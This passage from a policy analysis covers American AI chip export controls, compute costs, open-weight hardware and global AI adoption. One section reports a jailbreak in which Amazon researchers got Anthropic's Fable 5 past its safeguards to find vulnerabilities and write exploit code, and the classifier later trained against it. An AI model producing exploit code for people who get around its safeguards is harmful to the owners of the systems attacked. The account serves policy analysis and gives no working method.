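This holds only if p is below one in six. A lender who can't estimate p has good reason to wait.

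NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* reports that some lenders delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance, and that one bank declined a $372 million loan to Digital Halo for a Malaysian data center that serves Alibaba and other customers. Because the banks were worried about Chinese customers, these examples are better evidence about the limit on renting compute to Chinese companies than about the new country requirement.

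Other lenders still finance these projects, but according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026), they increasingly require borrowers to prove that they have an American export license before drawing the money to buy chips. This protects the bank, but the borrower has to pay for land, construction and power before knowing whether any chips will arrive. That risk is easy for Google to carry but probably too great for a Thai start-up.

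### From three tiers to five countries

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have divided countries into three tiers and limited most of them to a quota of chips. Eighteen close allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. Every other country, from India to Kenya, got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* explains that BIS would presume approval until a country had used up its allocation.

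The effect of such a cap depends on how many chips a country wants. Suppose a country wanted 50,000 H100s in 2025 and two and a half times as many each year after that. By the end of 2027 it would have wanted 487,500, and the cap would have covered a tenth of them. A country that started at 2,000 and grew at the same rate would have wanted 19,500 in total and never reached the cap. The rule also exempted small orders, up to a yearly limit that WilmerHale puts at more than twice the 12 million TPP in the current remote-access rule. So the caps would have held back countries like India, Brazil and Malaysia but hardly affected the poorest.

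FedScoop quoted a statement in which Nvidia's Ned Finkle objected that the rule would control technology already found in gaming computers. Most exporters would have had to comply from May 15, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS abandoned the rule that month, so we can't tell from data on chip deliveries what effect the caps would have had.

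The November 2026 rule replaced the worldwide caps with an export license requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of their intended use. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up with Chinese users. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the four Asian countries as hubs for smuggling chips to China or renting them to Chinese developers. He cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. He calls Brazil the outlier, though he points to its size as a computing hub and its loose rules on disclosing who runs a company.

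BIS will review applications case by case and consider how well each country enforces its own export controls, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The five countries could therefore end up with unequal access to chips. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute notes that Singapore and Malaysia already have export control laws, Thailand has not fully implemented its own, and Indonesia has no dedicated law. Singapore has already begun talks with Washington about trusted access for its companies. Indonesia, which has by far the largest population and the weakest controls, may wait longest for approval.

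The table compares the two regimes. The last column is based on A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and, for the United Arab Emirates, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The limit on serving Chinese customers applies in every row.

| Destination | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan | No cap | No export license needed |
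| India, Kenya, the Philippines, Chile | National cap | No export license needed |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | National cap | Export license, decided case by case; US-headquartered buyers exempt |
| Saudi Arabia | National cap | Export license, with a presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | National cap | Export license, with a presumption of approval; preapproved buyers exempt |
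| China | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for some weaker chips |

The current rules are looser for India and Kenya than the ones BIS abandoned. But BIS can add countries to the third row, and Fedasiuk expects that it might, so a lender in Manila has some reason to worry about a requirement that doesn't yet apply there.

### The exemption for American buyers

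A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without an export license, as long as the seller files monthly reports with BIS. Amazon can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian telephone company has to apply for one and wait. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, told CNA that the license requirement affects "anyone who wants to own their own chips", including research institutes and national AI projects. He thinks organizations that rent from an American cloud provider will be less affected.

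The exemption can therefore raise the amount of compute inside a country while reducing the part that its own companies own. Take an invented country with 100,000 H100s, 60,000 of them in American data centers and 40,000 in local ones. Without a license requirement, both groups grow two and a half times in a year:

- American-owned: 150,000
- Locally owned: 100,000
- Total: 250,000

Now suppose the requirement delays local buyers by six months, so they get only about 63,000 chips. American companies take over the sites and electricity that local companies can't use and reach 200,000. The country ends the year with 263,000 chips, 5 percent more than it would have had, but the locally owned share is 24 percent instead of 40. The second projection counts chips by location, so it would show an improvement.

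In *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026), analysts at Malaysia's Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand to shift toward American customers and operators without Chinese links. They think American cloud companies that struggle to build at home could expand in Malaysia, which has already secured electricity for 12.3 gigawatts of planned data centers. The analysts cover construction companies, though, which earn the same whether Google or a local firm owns the building.

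The owner of the chips decides who gets service and on what terms, and the US government can give orders to an American owner. In an emergency, the Malaysian government could in principle seize chips on its territory, but they would be hard to keep running without the supplier's software and spare parts.

The remote-access limit also applies to data centers that American companies operate, according to WilmerHale. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia. Oracle, which is based in Texas, can import those chips without a license, but it would need one to rent them to Tencent because the deal is far above the threshold of about 750 H100s. Lenders to Bridge Data Centres also hesitated, although it belongs to Bain Capital, an American investment firm.

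### What a six-month delay costs

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, which is about 2.5 times a year. If a country's compute grows at that rate and each shipment arrives late, its shortfall at any moment is:

shortfall = 1 − g^(−d)

where g is the yearly growth factor and d is the delay in years. For six months:

1 − 2.5^(−0.5) = 1 − 0.63 = 0.37

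Suppose a country starts 2027 with 100,000 H100s and would have reached 250,000 a year later. With a six-month delay, it starts 2028 with about 158,000, the number it would otherwise have had in mid-2027. That is about 37 percent less compute than it would have had without the delay. If the world total stays the same because other buyers take the chips, a country that would have had 2 percent of the world's compute has about 1.3 percent.

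The result depends heavily on the assumed delay and growth rate. A three-month delay would leave a country with 20 percent less computing power. A six-month delay would leave it with only 18 percent less if compute grows by half each year, which is more realistic for a country without a data-center boom. Growth at the leading supercomputers may also be a poor guide to national growth.

The percentage stays the same for as long as the delay lasts, because the country is always half a year behind where it would otherwise be. If shipments instead stop once for six months and the backlog then arrives all at once, the shortfall disappears. Nvidia's reported halt to server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries could turn out this way. According to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story based on unnamed sources, it was unclear in November whether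 the halt was temporary. RHB, a Malaysian investment bank, expects chip orders for projects already under construction to remain largely intact for six to twelve months.

Buyers can also plan around a predictable delay, but not around one that might last two months or twelve. A company that knows an export license takes six months can apply six months earlier, though it must then commit to a chip and a price sooner. In November a cloud executive complained in the Financial Times story that nobody knew how to apply, and a Kuala Lumpur banker said in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) that he expected the industry to wait three to six months for more clarity. BIS has published some guidance since then. Faster and more predictable decisions might help these countries more than a higher approval rate.

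### Electricity, capital and customers

Licensing can't explain most of the existing gap in computing power between countries. Kenya has very few advanced chips, even though it needs no American export license for them and didn't need one under the 2022 and 2023 rules. Abolishing every license requirement would therefore not remove the causes of Kenya's low share.

Unreliable electricity and high borrowing costs both make it harder to build computing clusters in poor countries. Suppose two companies each buy a cluster for $40 million and repay the loan in equal yearly installments over four years. At 6 percent interest, the yearly payment is about $11.5 million. At 16 percent, which is not unusual in a poor country, it is $14.3 million. The second company pays 24 percent more for the same chips, before electricity, and has to recover the difference from customers who could instead rent from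 the first company over the internet.

Demand from Chinese companies explains much of Malaysia's success. After the 2022 chip controls, builders and lenders in Southeast Asia rushed to serve Chinese companies that wanted to rent the chips they couldn't buy. The controls increased the region's compute for four years, until the November rule began to reverse the gain. American export controls will probably leave Malaysia worse off than it was in October 2026, but it may still be better off than if Chinese companies had always been free to buy Nvidia chips and install them at home.

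Some of the data centers counted in the projected losses would not have been built anyway. A source in Shanghai told The Straits Times that up to half of the future capacity for which companies have signed contracts in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rules. The source also said that operators had reserved more electricity than they might need, to lock in a price. Malaysia has approved 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, but only 55 were operating in November. Malaysia's government said in October that data centers would have to pay for electricity they contracted for and didn't use, which would discourage speculative projects with or without an American rule.

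These causes have different implications for the projection. If Malaysia is already among the ten best-supplied countries, sending chips meant for Johor to Texas instead would reduce Malaysia's supply without changing the share held by countries outside the ten. The projection could then come true because American companies keep building at home, while nearly all the harm from the licensing rules falls on countries in the top ten.

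### Exports that Washington encourages

The US government also promotes some AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting complete American AI packages that combine chips, data-center equipment, models and software. The program aims to have other countries build on American technology before they build on Chinese technology. This aim is also a reason to expect BIS to approve many applications from the five countries, since a refusal could lead buyers there to choose Huawei.

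The Gulf states have benefited most visibly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It eased the rules for the United Arab Emirates again in July 2026. Both countries now have a presumption of approval, which Malaysia and Brazil lack.

These deals move compute away from the United States, which narrows the gap between it and other countries. They do much less to raise the share held by countries outside the top ten. The Gulf states have cheap energy, public money and close relations with Washington, and if they build what they have planned, they will probably be among the ten best-supplied countries by 2028. Compute sent to Abu Dhabi would then count toward the top ten's share, and the projection would come true partly because the United States had approved the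 exports.

### Spare capacity in Southeast Asia

Data centers that lose Chinese customers need others to rent their chips. In The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, Ronit Jain, who runs the New York start-up Liquid Compute, says that Asian operators who sold to Tencent and other Chinese companies have excess capacity. His company's index of B300 rental prices fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. If prices in the region fell far enough, Malaysian universities and Indonesian start-ups could afford compute that Chinese companies had been outbidding them for.

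The evidence for this is thin. Jain's company is building an exchange for trading compute, so it has an interest in publicity about prices. The index tracks more than 200 companies and isn't specific to Southeast Asia. The price began to fall in October, before BIS announced the rule, and even then it was 58 percent higher than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had also told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, so some operators may already have been looking for new customers.

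Local users may not get the spare chips. Jain says the operators are trying to sell the capacity to American buyers, who can use chips in Johor over the internet almost as easily as chips in Virginia. If those buyers take it, prices would fall a little everywhere rather than a lot in Malaysia. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States, which suggests local demand is too small to absorb the capacity Chinese companies leave behind.

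How much capacity will become available is also uncertain. The upper limit is 700 megawatts, half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts. The actual amount should be lower because some Chinese customers will get export licenses, some are below the threshold and some don't use AI chips. A source familiar with DayOne, a large operator, told The Straits Times that TikTok uses DayOne's sites for ordinary processors, which the rule doesn't cover.

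Any fall in compute prices may be brief, because empty racks discourage further data center construction. S&P analysts quoted by NDTV expect lenders to remain cautious about new projects even if Washington reverses the rule. Local buyers could therefore get cheaper compute in 2027 but face a shortage in 2029.

### Measuring the effect of the license requirement

BIS's decisions are the most direct evidence. Its regulations require it to decide an application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for information from the applicant or assurances from a foreign government. If most applications for the five countries take 90 days or less, the formula above gives a shortfall of about 20 percent at most, and less for buyers who apply early. If they take a year, the shortfall is 60 percent. Refusals are harder to interpret, because companies that expect one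 won't apply. A fall in applications from local companies while American companies' reported shipments rise would suggest this is happening.

Comparing prices between countries shows where computing power is plentiful or scarce. If the same chip rents for less in Johor than in Virginia, Malaysia has spare capacity that local users can benefit from. If rents fall together in both places, the cause is global. If a Malaysian company has to pay much more than a Philippine one to buy the same server rack, it faces a shortage, as buyers in China do.

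New capacity matters most and is the hardest to measure. The five countries can be compared with similar ones that need no export license, such as Malaysia with the Philippines, or Brazil with Chile and Mexico. The Malaysian comparison is less clear because Malaysia also had more Chinese customers to lose than the Philippines did, and the limit on serving them began on the same day as the license requirement. Brazil is the better case because Chinese developers have rented far less there, as far as is known. A slowdown in Brazil that Chile and Mexico don't share would more likely come from the license requirement itself.

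As in the earlier example of the invented countries A and B, the comparison exaggerates the effect if the rule also changes the comparison group. If a seller sent 10,000 chips to the Philippines because BIS had refused them to Malaysia, the comparison would show an effect of 20,000 chips, even though Malaysia received only 10,000 fewer.

A comparison within each country avoids some of these problems. American-owned and locally owned data centers in Malaysia face the same electricity prices and government, but only the local ones need an export license. If both served few Chinese customers before November 2026 and the American ones then grew much faster, the license requirement is the most likely reason, although American companies also borrow more cheaply. If American companies install chips on sites that local companies gave up, this would widen the gap in the same way as chips moving between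 countries.

Malaysia may soon publish some data on its computing power. Its trade ministry is preparing a law requiring data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the law will cover only chips under American export controls. If operators replaced Nvidia chips with Huawei chips, which the law may not cover, the official count would fall even if the country's computing power did not.

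## What countries without their own computing power can still use

A country with very few AI chips can still have many AI users, because a server in Virginia can process a question typed in Malawi. A foreign company can supply the finished service. A local organization can also rent chips abroad to run a model, or download open weights and run them on its own machines.

| Route | Cost | Needs | How a country can lose it |
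|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign service | Free, or about $20 a month; businesses pay by the amount of text | Internet, an account and usually a bank card | The developer or its government can end access overnight |
| Rented chips | About $22,000 a year for one H100; about $525,000 for enough to run the largest open models | Engineers, a model to run, a good connection | The data center can end the contract, or its supplier's government can require an export license |
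| Open weights at home | A few thousand dollars for a small model; about $600,000 for the largest | Hardware, engineers and steady electricity (about 30 kilowatts for the largest models) | Nobody can recall the weights, but new versions, chips and spare parts can stop coming |

The rents assume $2.50 an hour for each H100.

For most people in the poorest countries, price and lack of internet access are bigger obstacles than export rules. A $20-a-month AI subscription costs $240 a year, which is more than a fifth of average income in any country the World Bank classes as low-income (roughly $1,100 a person or less) and about 0.3 percent of average income in the United States. Free versions help only people who are online, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that about a quarter of the population of low-income countries was online in 2025.

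The November 2026 rule limits chip rentals by companies from some very poor countries as well as from China. Katten lists Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea and Haiti among the countries whose companies face the limit of 12 million TPP per data center. Few companies there would reach it, since that would take about 750 H100s, which cost about $16 million a year to rent. But data center operators now have a reason to ask where every customer is based, and some may find it simpler to turn away small customers from the listed countries.

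### The hardware for open weights

At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 35 H100s. Users can round published weights to 4 bits, or half a byte, which usually costs a little accuracy. A model of K3's size then fills:

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

At 80 gigabytes per H100, storing the weights takes at least 18 chips. The model also needs memory for the text of every conversation it is handling. H100s normally come eight to a server, so the practical minimum is three servers, or 24 chips, which leaves about half a terabyte for conversations.

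Those 24 chips cost the same whether they are busy or idle. Suppose each ministry employee uses 50,000 tokens a day, 250 days a year, and a commercial service charges $3 per million tokens. The service would cost $37.50 per employee per year. The ministry would need about 14,000 employees before renting its own chips became cheaper, and the chips would have to be able to process all of their tokens.

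Buying can cost less than renting. A rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips costs about $600,000 internationally and has enough memory for the same model. Payments on a four-year loan at 16 percent would be about $214,000 a year, less than half the rent on 24 H100s. The buyer also pays for electricity and repairs, and bears the loss if the power fails or too few people use the rack.

Training costs far more than either. At the same hourly price, the 5,800 H100s needed to repeat the largest known Chinese training run in 100 days would cost about $35 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. A country that uses open weights avoids that expense but still has to pay to run the model.

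Small models need much less hardware to run. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 35 billion parameters needs 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on one good workstation. Its speed depends on how much data the machine must read from memory for each token. If the model uses all its parameters for each token, a computer that reads 60 gigabytes a second can produce at most three or four tokens a second. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, or 1.5 gigabytes, so the same computer could reach about 40 tokens a second. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, ran the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 on his laptop.

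A researcher willing to wait could run even a very large model without AI chips by keeping it in a server's ordinary memory. If the model has 95 billion active parameters, the server has to read 47.5 gigabytes for each token, so a server that reads 500 gigabytes a second could produce about ten tokens a second. That speed is enough for one person but far too slow for a ministry.

Small open models therefore matter most to the poorest users. A school or clinic can run one on a single shared machine, without a bank card or a steady internet connection. Small models make more mistakes on long or difficult tasks, and many work badly in languages with little text online, but local developers can adapt them. For example, Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit, built UlizaLlama from Meta's Llama to help answer questions that pregnant women and new mothers text in Swahili. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*,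 a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists UlizaLlama among regional models.

Export controls also affect small models least. Small models fall far below the size threshold in China's draft controls, and a clinic in Kenya doesn't need an American export license for a workstation to run them.

Poorer users can reach large open models through cloud companies. Any of these companies can host K3, so a start-up in Ghana can choose among competing hosts without owning a chip. If Moonshot kept the weights private, it would be the only seller and could charge more. China's draft export controls could weaken this competition without reducing the number of releases. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites the analyst Alex Colville, who thinks compliance requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers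 and global cloud providers. MOFCOM's promise of immediate clearance should limit the damage, but Colville says it is unclear what the promise will mean in practice.

### The order of June 12, 2026

A foreign service needs no local hardware, but the supplier's government can shut it off, as the United States did with Anthropic's newest models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic intended it for Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use its models to find security holes in their own systems. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the program that month, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove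 and Metz, 2026).

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get an export license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

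Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send privately to tell one company that it needs a license for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown lawyers writing on Mondaq, he cited two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

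### The government's reasons and the objections

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, officials seem to have feared that a jailbreak would give the public and foreign spies the hacking abilities Anthropic had reserved for Glasswing.

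The administration also thought Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that does such evaluations.

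Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique revealed nothing special. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. If K2.7's weights are public, like those of K2.5 and K2.6, foreign intelligence services could already have downloaded a model able to do what Amazon had shown.

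On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether unrestricted open-weight models had the capability that worried the department, and whether officials had tested all models by the same standard. Rep. Liccardo's office published their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

The order is easier to defend as a precaution against jailbreaks nobody had found yet. Three days after the launch, officials could not know how much further Amazon's method might go, and Anthropic says perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. But every developer's models share that weakness, so this reasoning would justify blocking nearly any powerful model. Lutnick's letter did not include the government's evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had found more than Amazon did.

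Lawyers doubted that answering a prompt is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic releases no technology to users because they never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But they don't count sharing object code as a release, even if an engineer could laboriously work back from it to the source code. The essay predicts that the Commerce Department will argue that access is equivalent to release because users can copy a model from its answers, a process called distillation. It calls this argument weak because distillation is much like reconstructing source code from object code.

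Lutnick's letter named only the models, but a different legal theory treats each answer as controlled technology. This would avoid the question of whether the technology was released, since the user plainly receives the answer. However, officials would have to say which controlled items the answers help someone develop.

The Mayer Brown lawyers object to the order's scope. Lutnick cited a regulation on the military intelligence services of particular countries, yet used it to require a license for every foreigner. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that these powers were built for separate transfers of an identifiable item, so they fit poorly with a service that anyone can call from anywhere at any time.

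An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on that argument.

### What Anthropic restored

On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Organizations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and so could Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed blocked even though it had more safeguards, presumably because a short list of organizations is easier to vet than the public. The same day, OpenAI agreed to the administration's request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

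Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The company had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless programming requests, so Fable 5 was slightly less useful when it returned worldwide on July 1 than before the controls.

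Access to Mythos 5 returned much more slowly outside the United States. The model no longer needed an export license, but Anthropic at first restored it only to some American organizations and said it was coordinating with the government on the rest. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 by September, more than three months after Anthropic had proposed giving it access. Neither the agency nor the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been among the first foreign organizations to test the original Mythos, got the newer Mythos 5.1. If wealthy allies with expert evaluators had to wait this long, a bank in Zambia would probably wait longer.

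Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

During the 18-day shutdown, Fable 5 users had to switch to the next best model they could get, often Opus 4.8. That matters little to a student writing an essay but a great deal to a company whose product depends on Fable 5. An order covering every American model would do far more harm, especially to people who rely only on those models. They would have to turn to open weights or to Chinese services, which Beijing's draft controls would not cover.

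### AI use by country

AI use differed widely between rich and poor countries well before the June order. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank working paper (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), estimated that 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in mid-2025, compared with 5.8 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so about 0.2 percent of their total population used it. These figures cover only ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, so they understate AI use in upper-middle-income countries.

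Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimates the use of all generative AI products. In *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, it divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South:

| Share of working-age people using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 |
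| North's share divided by South's | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The gap grew in percentage points while the ratio stayed the same, so both "widening" and "stable" are fair descriptions. Microsoft estimates AI use from its own products' data and adjusts for devices it can't observe, so its figures are less reliable where most people go online by phone. The Global South includes many middle-income countries, so its average overstates AI use in the poorest ones.

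Anthropic's country index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use for its size. In September 2025 Singapore scored about 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Across countries, use per person was about 0.7 percent higher for each 1 percent of additional income per person. On that pattern, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5). In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted use had risen from 45 to 48 percent. The index covers only Claude, which is especially popular with programmers, so it is a poor measure of AI use among people who mainly use free chatbots.

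Evidence from OpenAI is more encouraging. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT use grew especially fast in countries with incomes of $10,000 to $40,000 a person. Those countries may be catching up while the poorest, with incomes a tenth as high or lower, are not.

All these figures cover the period before June 2026, so neither the order on Anthropic's models nor the Chinese draft can explain them. Income, internet access and language are more likely causes. Price seems to matter too. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, and gave the free chatbot as one reason. Most of them probably used DeepSeek's own servers, so they could keep using it even if the company stopped publishing weights.

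RUSI expects security restrictions on American models to widen the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and to push developing economies toward other suppliers. Switching suppliers could also narrow the gap in use, because a free Chinese service might reach more people in poor countries than a restricted American one, though perhaps with a weaker model that depends on Beijing.

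### Tests of whether controls widen the difference

If fewer open models are released, hosted models should be affected before total use is. The number of companies offering the best open model and the price they charge per token would show whether competition had weakened. If both stayed steady and use later slowed in poor countries, the cause would probably be something other than the drop in releases.

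A difference-in-differences comparison of countries with similar incomes but different reliance on open models would give a more direct estimate. Researchers would have to measure each country's reliance before open releases fell. Download counts would be a poor measure because one download can serve many people or none.

Changes in the use of small and large models also need to be counted separately. If developers kept publishing models that fit on a workstation and withheld only the largest, use should continue to grow in schools and clinics with their own machines. Businesses that depend on hosted versions of the largest open models would be affected first. If use slowed equally in both groups, the withheld models would be an unlikely explanation.

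The June shutdown is an imperfect test of a service cutoff because everyone lost Fable 5 at the same moment. Anthropic could compare how many customers returned in July in countries that had used the model more and less. But the result would also reflect a price change. Anthropic included Fable 5 in several subscription plans only until July 7 and then charged for it through usage credits, which would deter customers in poorer countries most. Data on total AI use, including rival services, would show whether the people who left had stopped using AI or switched to another service.

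If Anthropic or another developer became able to verify users' nationality, a future order could block foreigners while Americans kept access. Americans would then be the comparison group that the June shutdown lacked. If AI use fell more in poor countries than in rich foreign ones, and stayed lower after access returned, the cutoff would have widened the gap in use between them. A temporary drop of the same size everywhere outside the United States would not have widened it.

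## Why restricted buyers might build their own: theory and past cases

A company that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could wait for it to come back, switch to another model or start building its own. The third projection assumes that export controls push some buyers into building. Economic theory gives three reasons why they might. A buyer may want insurance against another cutoff. Scarcity makes it worthwhile to find ways of using less of the restricted good. Domestic suppliers also gain customers when foreign supply is cut off. Past controls on encryption, satellites and electronics show when these incentives have worked.

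### Insurance against a cutoff

Keeping an alternative ready is worth the expense if

p × L > c

where p is the chance of a cutoff in a given year, L is the loss it would cause and c is the yearly cost of the alternative. A 5 percent chance of losing $50 million justifies spending up to $2.5 million a year. A buyer who could not survive the loss would pay more, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than fires cost them on average.

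Building a frontier model usually costs more than the expected loss from a cutoff. Repeating the largest known Chinese training run would cost about $35 million in chip rental alone, and a developer has to replace a model roughly every year to stay near the frontier. At a 5 percent chance of a cutoff, that expense makes sense only for a buyer who stands to lose at least $700 million. A company that earns $10 million a year from a product built on Fable 5 would have lost about $500,000 in the 18-day shutdown, even with no substitute. The insurance argument therefore applies much better to governments, or to large groups of companies that share the cost, than to single firms.

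Most buyers can also protect themselves against a cutoff without training a model. They can download Kimi K3's weights for almost nothing and sign a standby contract with a company that hosts them. Fear of a cutoff should therefore raise demand for open models more reliably than it raises the number of developers who make them, and the third projection is about the number of developers.

The insurance also has to work when the cutoff comes. If the alternative would replace a share s of what the buyer lost, and there is a chance q that the same dispute disables the alternative too, its yearly value is

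p × L × s × (1 − q)

Suppose a national model could do 80 percent of the work of a foreign service, but a government that blocked the service would have a 50 percent chance of also blocking the chips the model runs on. With the earlier figures, the national model is worth $1 million a year instead of $2.5 million. Chips already in the country lower q for a while, but not for the next model.

### Research that saves the scarce input

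The British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive than the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. The price gap for Nvidia's B300 servers shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a developer that planned to buy 100 racks finds a method that does the same work with 80. The method would save $12 million at the international price of about $600,000 a rack, and $56 million at the $2.8 million that a rack has sold for in China.

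That calculation assumes the Chinese developer would still buy 100 racks at the higher price. If its budget is $60 million wherever it buys, it can afford only 21 racks in China. The method then saves about four racks, again worth $12 million. Scarcity therefore creates a stronger incentive only for companies that can spend more when prices rise.

Scarcity of other materials has had this effect. In 2010, China cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Research cited in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that industries around the world that relied heavily on rare earths then innovated more, and that new suppliers appeared.

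A laboratory can test a new magnet with a few grams of metal, but testing a new way to train a large model can take thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute went to experiments and other research, and much less to the final training runs of released models. A developer with a tenth of the chips can test fewer ideas and has to test them on smaller models, and some methods that work at small scale fail at large scale. Chip limits therefore give developers more reason to look for ways to save compute, but also make those ways harder to find.

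### Customers for domestic suppliers

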